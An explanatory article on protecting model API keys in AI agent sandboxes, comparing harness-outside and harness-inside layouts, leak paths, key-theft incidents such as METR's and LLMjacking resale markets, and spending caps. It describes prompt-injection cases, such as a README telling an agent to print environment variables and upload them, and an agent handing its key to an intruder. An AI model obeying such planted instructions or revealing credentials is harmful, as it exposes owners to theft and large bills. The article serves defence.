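# Keeping Model Keys out of AI Agent Sandboxes: Credential Forwarding, Host-Side Brokers and Egress Allowlists

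## Why does an AI agent in a sandbox need a model key?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do work on a computer. A coding agent, for example, reads a repository, edits files, runs the tests and tries again. Nobody reads every command before it runs, so careful operators run the commands in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. The host is the trusted machine or service outside the sandbox that creates and supervises it.

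The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and other software reaches it over the internet through the provider's API (application programming interface). The provider has to know whom to bill, so each request carries a secret string, usually an API key. "Model key" here means any secret that authorises model calls and identifies the account to bill, whether it is an API key or a login token.

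A model key is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines bearer tokens, a common family of web login tokens, as ones that any holder can use without also proving possession of a cryptographic key. An API key works the same way, so a provider cannot tell the owner from a thief by the key alone. If someone copies the key, the owner's software keeps working, and the owner is billed for the thief's usage.

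### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, a program that sends prompts to the model and carries out the actions specified in its replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for a specific action such as listing the files in a directory. After each tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message.

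Each call to the model is an ordinary web request whose Authorization header carries the credential. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answering a single user message. Codex's requests are also stateless, so each one carries the whole conversation so far and none depends on a session stored at the provider. Whichever machine runs the loop therefore has to authenticate every request until the task ends.

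### Two places to put the harness

What happens to the key depends mostly on whether the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox or inside it. In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, a post from the agent-software company LangChain, Chase (2026) calls the first layout "sandbox as tool" and the second "agent in sandbox".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its open-source evaluation framework Inspect on the first layout. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in as the model requests them. According to the framework's manual, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process on the host. When that code needs something done in the sandbox, it passes a command to a function named `exec()`, and the container runs the command and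 returns the output.

In Inspect, only commands and files pass between the host and the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a model key or even network access. If the operator supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect generates one that gives the container no network access. Model calls still work because the evaluation process makes them from the host.

With this layout, the key is only as secure as the host process that holds it. UK AISI warns that custom tools running in the evaluation process can reach the internet regardless of the container's settings, and the toolkit announcement lists injection attacks on Inspect's own Python code as a possible future risk. An attacker must still escape the sandbox, or trick a program outside it, to reach the key.

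Commercial services use the same arrangement. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a system in which OpenAI hosts the harness and the customer attaches an "environment" for running commands, which can be a remote sandbox, a Docker container or the customer's own laptop.

When the harness runs inside the sandbox, the whole agent is a program in the container, so every model call starts there and must be authenticated. *Hosting the Agent SDK*, Anthropic's deployment guide for its agent toolkit, describes this setup. The toolkit starts a process called `claude`, which manages a shell, a working directory and the session's files. That process needs an outbound connection to Anthropic's API, and it reads the key from an environment variable (a named value that a program receives from whatever started it) called `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`.

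An easy way to give an agent a model key is credential forwarding, which means copying a secret from the host into the sandbox, typically as an environment variable or a file. For example, the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks in containers, shows the user adding `--ae OPENAI_API_KEY=$OPENAI_API_KEY` to the run command. The user's shell fills in the value, and Harbor passes it to the agent. An engineer who signs in to a coding agent from a terminal inside the container forwards nothing, but the login still leaves a token on the container's disk.

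### Why people put the harness inside anyway

The first layout needs no key in the sandbox, but people choose the second mostly because the agent they want already exists. Claude Code and Codex CLI were written to run on a developer's machine next to the files they edit, and they run unmodified in a container with the tools their makers gave them. Harbor's *Agents* supports both layouts and reports that most agents are integrated the installed way, with custom tools as the stated advantage. Benchmarks that measure how well Claude Code performs also have to run Claude Code itself, because running the same model in a different harness would not measure Claude Code's performance.

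Moving a packaged harness out of the sandbox takes considerable work. Luzzardi argues for doing so in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, but acknowledges the difficulties. Off-the-shelf harnesses rely on a local filesystem to store notes and reusable instructions. When Luzzardi's company, Mendral, put the agent loop on its own servers, it had to build a layer that sends some file operations to the sandbox and others to a database. Shell commands bypass that layer, and Luzzardi says the company's guards against this are imperfect. New Claude Code features also tend to rely on local files, so the layer needs ongoing work. Mendral sells the product it built this way, so it has an interest in favoring this layout, but the difficulties it admits run against that interest and are probably the most reliable part of the post.

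Running the harness outside the sandbox also adds latency, because each command crosses a network boundary. Chase considers this latency the main drawback for jobs made of many small commands.

Running the harness outside the container can also be faster, though. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with everything in one container, and liked that file edits were direct and that there were no interfaces between services to design. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that after Anthropic moved the harness out, the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container before its first model call. Some uses require the agent to run outside the container. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* supports only external agents, because the training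 software has to generate each turn with the model being trained, and an agent inside the container uses its own model.

Anyone writing a harness from scratch has good reasons to keep it on the host. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends this and treats running it inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes. But most people don't write their own harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a shared container, where code runs beside the credentials, as a common choice among teams taking agents into production.

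### What isolation does not protect

Much of what runs in a sandbox is untrusted code, meaning code that hasn't been fully reviewed. It includes the commands the model writes, the packages those commands install, and the scripts that came with the repository. Some of this code may be malicious from the start.

An attacker can also get in through the model by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a repository whose README contains unusual instructions, which Claude Code might work into its actions in ways the operator did not expect. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection, but the guide still advises operators to add other defences.

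A sandbox stops a hostile package from reading files or interfering with other programs on the host. It does not protect a secret that the operator has placed inside the sandbox with the package, such as a forwarded model key.

Anthropic's *Development containers* warns that when Claude Code runs in a development container with its permission prompts switched off, the container does not prevent a malicious project from sending out anything accessible inside, including Claude Code's own credentials. Anthropic encountered the same problem in the one-container design of its hosted service, where it says a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment".

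Cutting off the network would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the agent, because a harness in the sandbox needs egress (outbound traffic) to at least the model provider. Running the harness there therefore means giving the sandbox both a key and an outbound connection.

### One task, followed through both layouts

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "fix this failing test" in a small Python project. The few third-party packages the project depends on are already in the container image. The model behaves the same in both layouts, which differ only in where the key is kept.

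| Step | Harness outside | Harness inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host creates the sandbox and copies the repository in | The key stays in the harness process on the host | The host copies the key in as an environment variable and starts the harness there |
| 2. The harness sends the task to the model | The key travels from host to provider | The key travels from sandbox to provider |
| 3. The model asks for a test run | The reply reaches the host; the key has not moved | The reply reaches the sandbox, where the key is |
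| 4. The tests run | Only the command enters the sandbox; the key is on the host | The tests run in the same container as the key |
| 5. The harness sends the test output to the model | The output crosses to the host, and the key again travels from host to provider | The key again travels from sandbox to provider |
| 6. The model asks for an edit and a second test run | The edit and the command enter the sandbox; the key is on the host | Both happen beside the key |
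| 7. The model reports that the test passes, and the host deletes the sandbox | The key is on the host, as before | The copy disappears with the container, unless something has already sent it elsewhere |

Step 4 is the dangerous one because running a test suite executes the project's code and every package it imports, and the developer has probably read little of that code. Suppose one package looks for API keys and posts them to a stranger's server. If the harness runs inside the container, the package can steal the model key, because the container holds the key and has a working internet connection. If the harness runs outside, there is no model key in the container to find, and Inspect's default settings would stop the package from sending one anywhere. The theft doesn't require the model to do anything wrong, since running the tests is a normal first step.

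Prompt injection can cause another failure at step 3. A README might contain an instruction for whoever repairs the tests to print all environment variables and upload them to a "debugging" address. A model that follows this instruction issues the command itself. In the outside layout, the model can still be deceived and could damage the repository or write a bad fix, but the command runs where there is no model key to print.

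In the inside layout, the harness needs an authenticated request to reach the provider at steps 2 and 5, but a component outside the sandbox, called a broker, can hold the key and authenticate the request. Chase's statement that API keys "must live inside the sandbox" in this layout is therefore too strong, though Chase also mentions that sandbox companies are working on vaults to address this. Inspect has a broker for testing packaged agents such as Claude Code. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes how the agent runs in the sandbox while its model calls go back to the host.

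## Who can read a key placed inside the sandbox?

Almost any program in the sandbox can read a forwarded key, and so can anyone who later obtains the sandbox's disk or logs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that keeping the key in a secrets manager doesn't change this if the manager then injects it into the environment, where code the agent writes can read it.

In the test-fixing example, the host put the key in one environment variable. By the end of the task there may be several more copies, because ordinary software passes variables on, prints them and saves them.

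### Where copies of the key end up

A program that starts another program normally gives it a copy of its own environment. If the harness holds the key in an environment variable, the shell it starts receives the key, and so do the test runner, the package installer and any programs they start, even though none of them needs it.

A program that didn't inherit the variable may still be able to read it. Linux exposes the environments of running processes, and one process can usually read the environment of another that runs under the same user account. The security vendor grith traced Claude Code and saw it try to read the environments of 752 processes. It succeeded for 256, which were all the processes running as the current user. grith considers the purpose legitimate, since Claude Code was looking for the user's shell settings, but a malicious program under that account would have the same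 access.

Other processes can also see command-line arguments. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with scripts for an agent to run. They found 520 that leaked credentials, and 77 of those put credentials in places such as command-line arguments.

Keys also sit in files. Many projects keep them in a `.env` file, a plain text list of variables loaded at start-up. Developers also set them in shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`. Coding agents can add their own credential files. For users who store their login in a file, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists `auth.json` in Codex's state directory, alongside the history, logs and caches. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands on a developer's own machine, but Anthropic notes that those commands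 can still read credential files by default.

If a program prints the key, the model usually receives it too, because the harness appends command output to the prompt. This was the most common problem Chen and colleagues found. Of the 1,371 issues they attributed to carelessness, 1,007 came from logging or print statements, many of them left over from debugging. One Google Workspace skill printed its login tokens every time it ran. Once a key is in the conversation, the agent can repeat it in an answer, a commit or a message to another service. Codex also sends the whole conversation so far with each request, so a key printed once can reach the model provider again with every later call.

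The harness may also save the conversation. Claude Code writes file contents and command output to a plain-text transcript, and Anthropic says only operating-system file permissions protect it. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default so that users can resume their sessions. A heap snapshot, a diagnostic copy of the program's memory, also contains any credentials the process held. Neither the automatic clean-up nor the command for purging a project's data deletes these snapshots.

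Keys can also end up in generated code, since an agent can get a script working quickly by writing the key directly into it. Chen and colleagues found hard-coded credentials in 107 skills, and in about 72% of these cases the commit history showed signs of AI assistance. That figure is weak evidence against coding assistants, because the study gives no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded credentials. There is clearer evidence that the leaks persist, since credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies after developers removed them from the original repositories.

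### How Codex saved shell variables in plain text

In one documented case, Codex CLI saved keys that nobody had asked it to save. At the start of a session, it takes a snapshot of the user's shell settings so that later commands run with the same aliases, functions and variables. OpenAI introduced the snapshot partly to fix sessions with missing variables.

The snapshot was a plain text file. Vaughan reports in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that its filter left out only two variables, which record the current and previous working directories. Every other variable was saved to disk, including any API keys. Codex already had a separate filter for the variables it passes to commands, but the snapshot code didn't use it.

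The problem was reported in OpenAI's public issue tracker on 3 July 2026 (issue 30971). A second report on 11 July (issue 32327) included a proposed patch that would exclude known credential names and common patterns such as names ending in `_TOKEN`. OpenAI had not merged a fix when Vaughan wrote.

OpenAI has since changed part of this. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a page that collects one Codex developer's commits, includes two changes dated 15 October 2026 that affect commands Codex runs through a remote executor. On supported shells, these commands now receive worthless placeholder strings instead of the real credentials. Codex substitutes the placeholders before it replays a snapshot. If it can't do this safely, it shows a warning and starts the shell with the real credentials.

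Neither commit message mentions the July reports or the snapshots that Codex writes during local sessions. Anyone running Codex locally should therefore check the snapshot directory and replace any key found there.

### Who might take the key

Prompt injection can make the agent reveal the key. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* acknowledges that the company's earlier design had this weakness.

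Chen and colleagues tested for this by running 3,156 suspect skills with Claude Code in containers that held fake credentials. They ran each skill three times normally and three times with hostile text planted in material the agent would read, such as a web page with instructions to output its API key. They found 237 skills that behaved acceptably in normal use but leaked credentials under attack. Because one leak in three attempts was enough to count, the result shows how many skills an attacker could exploit but gives little indication of how often an attack would work.

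Keys can also leak without an attacker. In the same tests, another 200 skills leaked credentials in ordinary runs because their developers had been careless. An agent can make a similar mistake. If a program fails with an authentication error, the agent may naturally print the environment to look for the cause, which puts the key in the transcript.

Package managers such as npm can run a package's own scripts during installation, and those scripts inherit the installer's environment. A malicious package can therefore take the key before any test imports the package. Some skills in Chen and colleagues' sample worked similarly. One advertised weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker.

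Opening a project has sometimes been enough to expose the user's key. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's configuration files run commands and send out the user's Anthropic API key. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, worked with Anthropic after reporting the flaws.

*The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Codex, found by researchers at the security company BeyondTrust. Codex passed the name of a Git branch to a shell without checking it, so someone with write access to a repository could hide commands in the name and steal the GitHub token from the agent's container. OpenAI finished patching this by 5 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The injected commands could have read a model key in the same environment just as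 easily.

Third-party tool servers are a less obvious risk. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some MCP servers are programs that the harness starts on the same machine. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the built-in sandbox with the user's full access. A remote server can't read the local environment, but it receives whatever the agent sends, which could include a key that has entered the conversation.

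A key may also be readable after the task ends. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for long-running agents. Its *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that any process or user with disk access can read saved transcripts. OpenClaw's sandbox workspaces can also accumulate copies of files. Someone who restores a backup or opens a transcript attached to a bug report may find a key without ever having access to the running sandbox. Deleting the container doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere.

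### Why partial remedies fall short

**Telling the model not to reveal the key** can influence only the model's behaviour. An install script runs regardless of the prompt. Even for the model, the instruction is a weak control. In *Caging the Agents*, an account of securing a company's fleet of AI agents, Maiti (2026) describes giving the agents rules against following instructions found in untrusted text. Maiti calls these rules the most brittle of the fleet's four planned layers of defence because they depend on the model obeying.

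Codex has a setting that hides environment variables from the programs it starts. By default, it passes on every variable except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). This filter catches `OPENAI_API_KEY` but would miss a password in `DATABASE_URL`. It also breaks tools that need a variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, often without a clear error, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

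Claude Code can remove environment variables from sandboxed commands, but the user has to name each one because Anthropic supplies no built-in list. This setting doesn't cover hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) or local MCP servers. A broader setting strips credentials from all the programs Claude Code starts.

Either way, the harness still has the key. A command may be able to read it, depending on how well the sandbox separates the command from the harness. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox normally hides information about other processes, but with that protection on, it can fail to start inside an unprivileged container. A weaker mode avoids the failure but exposes the information again, and Anthropic advises using it only when the outer container provides enough isolation. If the harness also runs inside that container, the container doesn't protect its key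 from commands running there.

Filtering environment variables doesn't protect secrets stored in files. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* that Codex can still read a `.env` file as ordinary text and include its contents in the prompt. Vaughan suggests removing plaintext secrets from the project, for example with agent-env, which can load them from an encrypted file and then start the agent. This stops the file from exposing the key but puts the key in the agent's environment.

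OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes some secrets available only during setup, when the system installs the project's dependencies. It removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't read them. This works well for a password to a private package server, but it can't work for a model key used by a harness in the sandbox, because the harness needs the key until its last call to the model.

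Restricting a key file's permissions keeps out other users, but in many sandboxes everything runs as one user, so the harness, the tests and every install script can still read the key. Vaughan notes that tighter permissions on the Codex snapshots keep out other accounts but not the agent or its MCP servers. Running commands under a different account from the harness would help, but the agent's file-reading tool may still run inside the harness, as it does in Claude Code. That tool would then need its own rule against opening the key file.

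**Redacting output.** *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Codex can remove bearer tokens from what it displays. This does not remove the copies in memory and on disk. Other filters also clean the transcript, but they have to recognise the secret. In *Redact client secrets and shell-stdin literal transcripts*, peyton-alt (2026) proposed new rules for one such tool after finding that it had missed values labelled as client secrets and secrets that one command passed directly to another. Pattern matching can also miss a key in an unexpected encoding, and a script that sends the key straight to a server produces no output to redact.

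### An audit of nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's paper shows where keys had accumulated on working machines at a company that supplies software to hospitals. The company ran nine OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. The agents called Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so their Bedrock credentials were model keys. Each machine held both the harness and its credentials, much like the inside layout.

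The auditor was another AI agent, with remote access to all nine machines. It searched shell start-up files, command history, OpenClaw's configuration and the agents' working directories for exposed secrets, and checked who could read the files. The first audit, on 11 March 2026, found problems on three machines.

| Machine | What the audit found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials in `.bashrc` | Fixed that day |
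| Galadriel | OpenClaw configuration file readable by every user | Fixed that day |
| Boromir | OpenClaw configuration file readable by every user | Fixed that day |
| Gandalf | Bedrock key in `.bashrc` | Fixed that day |
| Gandalf | `.env` files scattered through the workspace | Open |
| Boromir | `.env` file containing tokens | Open |

The other six machines had nothing above low severity. These results come from one audit of one company, so they can't show how common such exposure is elsewhere, but they do show how easily protections can become inconsistent across a company's machines. The company's two newer machine images kept credentials in `.env` files that only their owner could read. The second image was dated 9 March, but the audit still found keys in start-up files two days later. Maiti doesn't say whether the company had rebuilt the running machines from the new images.

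The proposed remedy is a sidecar proxy, a separate container that runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's credentials. The agent sends a model request to the sidecar, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. Maiti writes that this eliminates the kind of exposure found in the audit. The reasoning is sound for the agent's own container, which would no longer contain a key.

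The paper doesn't measure the effect, however, and there is no second audit to compare with the first. Its abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section lists the sidecar as part of a system the company was still migrating to. Maiti also reports a 90-day programme of improvements, but only 36 days separate the first machine image, dated 3 February, from the audit.

The same-day fixes may also have been incomplete. The clean-up removed the keys from the `.bashrc` files but saved backups, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. Unless the company replaced them, anyone who had already copied one could have kept using it.

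## What does a stolen model key cost, and do spending caps and short lifetimes contain the loss?

A stolen model key keeps working until the owner revokes it or the provider cuts it off, and some victims have faced bills of about a million dollars. One of the most detailed accounts of such a theft comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do.

### Three weeks on METR's account

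In March 2026, according to METR (2026), a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which covers public models. The researcher managed the agents through a "vibe-coded" dashboard, built mostly by prompting an AI model, and had deliberately put it on the open internet behind a Google login. A flaw in the app silently switched the login off, an error called failing open because the broken check lets everyone in instead of no one. The server stayed exposed for several days.

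METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent for its model provider's API key and installed a login on the server for later visits. The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR for free.

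METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. Its evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, the small chunks of text that providers use to measure and bill usage. Its staff were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, and not everyone could see the data on rate-limited requests in the internal usage dashboard. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time it couldn't set a limit on that kind of key.

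Once staff realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the personal server. They shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked the researcher's access and told the AI company concerned. The investigation found no compromise beyond the one key, and METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials on machines it doesn't control and began reviewing apps before researchers put them online. It also expanded its monitoring, reduced noisy alerts, shortened the life of some credentials and added spend alerts to keys where it could.

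The attacker got in through a public dashboard on an exposed server and didn't have to escape from a container. The case is still relevant to forwarded keys because the agent could read the key and repeat it to anyone who asked. In a sandbox, the same request could be in a README file that the agent reads. Closing the dashboard would not have stopped the spending, because the thief already had the key.

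In February 2026, a month before the theft, METR described a safer arrangement it already had, an internal proxy that checks a token on every model request. The proxy apparently did not protect a provider key that someone had copied to a personal server, because a broker protects only the keys that people keep behind it.

### The market for stolen access

METR doesn't know what its attacker did with the usage. Security companies call the theft of model access "LLMjacking", and Sysdig, one of them, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. A resale market has developed since then, so thieves can now sell access they have no use for themselves.

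Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) in November. The report describes how some criminals break in and collect access, while others run "LLM mixers", gateways that pool the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. Muncaster (2026) summarises this division of labour in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

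One mixer, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. The legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250, according to *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026). In one incident, an attacker supplying Jet Night used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to almost $1 million.

The thieves try to avoid setting off alarms early. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one group that tested each key with requests for a single token of output, which the victim's detection tools missed. Another attacker created short-lived service accounts, used them heavily and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims were billed for AI services they had never switched on, because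 the attackers had enabled them with stolen cloud credentials.

These are the large cases that Google chose to publish. As Duggan points out, Google gives neither the number of victims nor a total loss, so the figures don't show what a typical theft costs.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a similar account of resellers, which it calls "transfer stations". It has handled cases in which thieves used exposed credentials in a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before being stopped. Palo Alto Networks sells a gateway for managing model keys, so it benefits from alarm about key theft. Its account agrees with Google's on the scale of the worst cases and on the resellers' software, but neither company names its victims, and the two may have worked on some of the same incidents.

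The victims include small firms. In February 2026, someone used the Google key of a three-developer team in Mexico to run up about $82,000 in charges in two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The team normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* reports that Google responded that customers must secure their own credentials. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

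Short lifetimes contain the loss best when thieves wait before spending on a stolen key, and the evidence on how long they wait is mixed. Researchers at Stony Brook University planted working keys in 300 decoy container images on public registries. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, reports that a bot tested one of the Amazon keys within eight seconds of publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then someone emptied the balance in less than a day. The researchers think thieves had checked the keys, held them until a buyer came along and then resold them. An OpenAI key with a one-hour lifetime would have expired before anyone spent on it.

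Other thieves are faster. In Entro Security's test for *LLMjacking in the Wild*, strangers first probed leaked Amazon cloud keys after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the quickest. The transfer stations Unit 42 described went from theft to heavy use within minutes. A malicious package in a sandbox could be faster still, because it doesn't have to find the key on a public website first.

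### What else the key opens

A stolen key can cause damage beyond the bill if it gives access to more than public models. OpenAI's API, for instance, also handles vector stores, collections of files that a model can search, according to OpenAI's guide to rate limits. A key with full permissions may therefore let a thief reach documents the owner has uploaded. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that a key may also expose custom models, internal prompts and data pipelines. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own records could lose control over who queries that model.

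A stolen key can also give access to models that the public can't use. METR keeps keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards in a more protected class than keys for public models. The attacker got a key from the less protected class. With a key from the other class, the attacker could have asked a model questions that the public version would refuse to answer, and a few requests might be enough to do harm.

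Thieves can use even an ordinary key to pay for attacks on other people. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool that the security company Bitsight found for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. The seller claims more than a thousand findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. Heaton reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which criminals used stolen keys to run the agents that hunted for more keys.

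A thief can use some credentials to create others. In Google's cases, attackers with broad cloud permissions made new keys and switched on new services. Revoking the original credential doesn't end such a theft, because the owner also has to find whatever the thief created with it.

### The case for forwarding a limited key

A broker takes work to build and maintain. An operator might reasonably prefer to keep forwarding a key but limit its value to a thief by giving it a small budget, a short lifetime and permission only to call a model. The harness then runs unmodified, with no extra service between it and the provider.

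Some direct evidence suggests that restricting a key deters thieves. In the Stony Brook experiment, every AI key that someone drained had unrestricted permissions. Heaton doesn't say how many restricted keys the researchers planted, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

The financial argument is easier to check. Let *C* be the amount a key can still spend before the provider blocks it, *r* the fastest rate at which a thief can spend, and *T* the time from the theft until the key expires or the owner revokes it. Then:

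**loss ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *T*)**

A thief can run up charges on a stolen model key only until the key reaches its spending cap or expires, whichever comes first.

The thefts above give two rough values for *r*. METR's attacker used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $1,200 an hour. The Mexican firm's bill works out to a similar $1,700 an hour. Google's case involved almost $1 million in eight hours, or roughly $125,000 an hour, which is about a hundred times the rate in METR's case.

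That higher rate assumes the whole bill built up during those eight hours. Duggan attributes both the calls and the bill to Jet Night and one victim, but Sugue reports them as separate facts, and Google's headline figure for a single day is only "exceeding $100,000". The rate is at least possible, because it implies about $2 a call, and sending a long agent conversation to an expensive model can cost that much. It is best treated as a bad case to plan for. The METR figure is an average, so it understates the cost of the attacker's busiest hour.

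Without a spending cap, a one-hour key lifetime reduces the maximum loss at the METR rate from $600,000 to $1,200. At Google's rate, the loss could still reach $125,000. In theory, a $50 cap is much more effective because it would limit the loss to $50 at either rate. The thief would reach the cap in two and a half minutes at the METR rate and in about a second and a half at Google's.

That result depends on the provider enforcing the cap immediately, and providers don't promise this. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says its spend caps have a delay of about ten minutes and users must pay for any overage in that time. If a cap takes effect after a delay *d*, the most a thief can spend rises from *C* to *C* + *r* × *d*.

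| Limit on the stolen key | Maximum loss at $1,200 an hour | Maximum loss at $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Expires after one hour, no cap | $1,200 | $125,000 |
| $50 cap, enforced at once | $50 | $50 |
| $50 cap, enforced ten minutes late | $250 | About $20,900 |

At the higher rate, nearly all the loss in the last row comes from the delay, so lowering the cap from $50 to $5 would hardly reduce it, but lowering the spending rate would. Providers already limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute, and Willison (2024) noted that OpenAI's project keys let owners set their own limits for each model. If an operator set these low enough to hold spending to $60 an hour, ten minutes of delay would add only $10 to the loss. One agent fixing one test can probably work within that limit, but a company running hundreds of agents on a single project can't, which is a reason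 to give each job its own key or project.

### Which limits providers offer

OpenAI and Google both now offer spending caps that block requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a hard limit makes further requests fail with an error, while traffic continues after an alert. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, a single key can have its own hard limit.

Google has two systems for capping spending. One covers projects that use its Gemini models through AI Studio, its site for developers. The other is part of Google Cloud, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* sets out its rules. The Google Cloud system was in public preview when IT Brief UK reported on it, and each cap then covered one service in one project.

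| Provider's limit | What it covers | How quickly it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard spend limit | An organisation, a project or a single key, per month | Not instantly for organisations and projects; spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Gemini API project cap | One project, per month | After about ten minutes; the customer pays the overage |
| Google Cloud spend cap (preview) | One service in one project, per month | Within minutes for AI services; the customer pays the overage |

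Google Cloud applies the cap to estimated costs so that it can act before the final bill is ready. It ignores credits in these estimates, so a customer spending free credits, as METR was, could still hit the cap. Google Cloud advises setting the budget slightly below the true maximum to allow for the delay.

A prepaid balance can also act as a spending cap. OpenAI rejects requests once an organisation's credits run out, and new customers of Gemini's paid tiers start on prepaid billing. The balance limits the loss only if automatic top-ups are off.

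Users have reported spending caps that failed. In a forum post titled *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, one developer wrote that usage in May 2026 reached €1,006.55 against a limit of €600. The developer put the final two-day spike at about €409, so almost all of it seems to have come after the limit should have stopped usage.

OpenAI's caps have also changed. The project caps that Willison welcomed in 2024 rejected requests over the limit. Later, a post in OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quoted documentation that described project budgets as soft thresholds that didn't interrupt requests. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reported spending $1,800 against a $1,000 cap, and others disagreed about whether the caps had been working at all.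 These posts aren't strong evidence of how the current controls perform, but they are a good reason to set a low cap on a test key and deliberately exceed it before relying on caps.

All of these controls limit how much a key can spend, but not how long it works. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-term tokens where a platform supports them. On other platforms, the host can get much the same effect by creating a key for each run and revoking it when the run ends, if the provider lets software create and revoke keys. But revoking a key may not stop the charges at once. PPC Land mentions a developer who saw Gemini charges grow by $200 in the 20 minutes after deleting every key. Slow billing reports could explain that as easily as a key that still worked.

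### What a limited key leaves exposed

The bound applies to one stolen key. If hostile code stays in the sandbox, or gets into every new sandbox through the same infected package, it can steal each new key as it arrives. A hundred runs, each with a key capped at $50, could lose $5,000, plus whatever the thief spends during the delays. Someone still has to notice the theft, which METR's experience suggests may be hard for heavy users.

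Short-lived keys can expire before a long task finishes. A harness that works for six hours needs at least six one-hour keys. If the harness fetches them with a renewal credential stored in the sandbox, untrusted code can steal that credential and fetch keys too. If the host delivers them to the sandbox, untrusted code can still read each one. Operators can avoid renewal by making the key last as long as the longest task, but that gives a thief more time to use it.

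A cap can also cause an outage, because once a thief uses up a project's monthly budget, the provider blocks the owner's requests too. IT Brief UK reports that on Google Cloud the block stays until someone lifts it by hand. Setting the cap higher makes an outage less likely but increases the possible loss, and an organisation with large, irregular workloads may find no figure that is both safe and usable. Separate caps for each key reduce this problem, since a thief can then exhaust only one job's budget.

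The thief must also be unable to change the cap. Unit 42 describes attackers using stolen developer accounts to remove billing limits and disable usage alerts. A key that can only call a model doesn't allow this, but a cloud credential with administrative permissions might. Torii, which sells software-management tools, points out that no provider's cap counts spending at another, so an agent that uses several providers needs a cap at each one. The maximum total loss is then the sum of the maximum losses at each provider.

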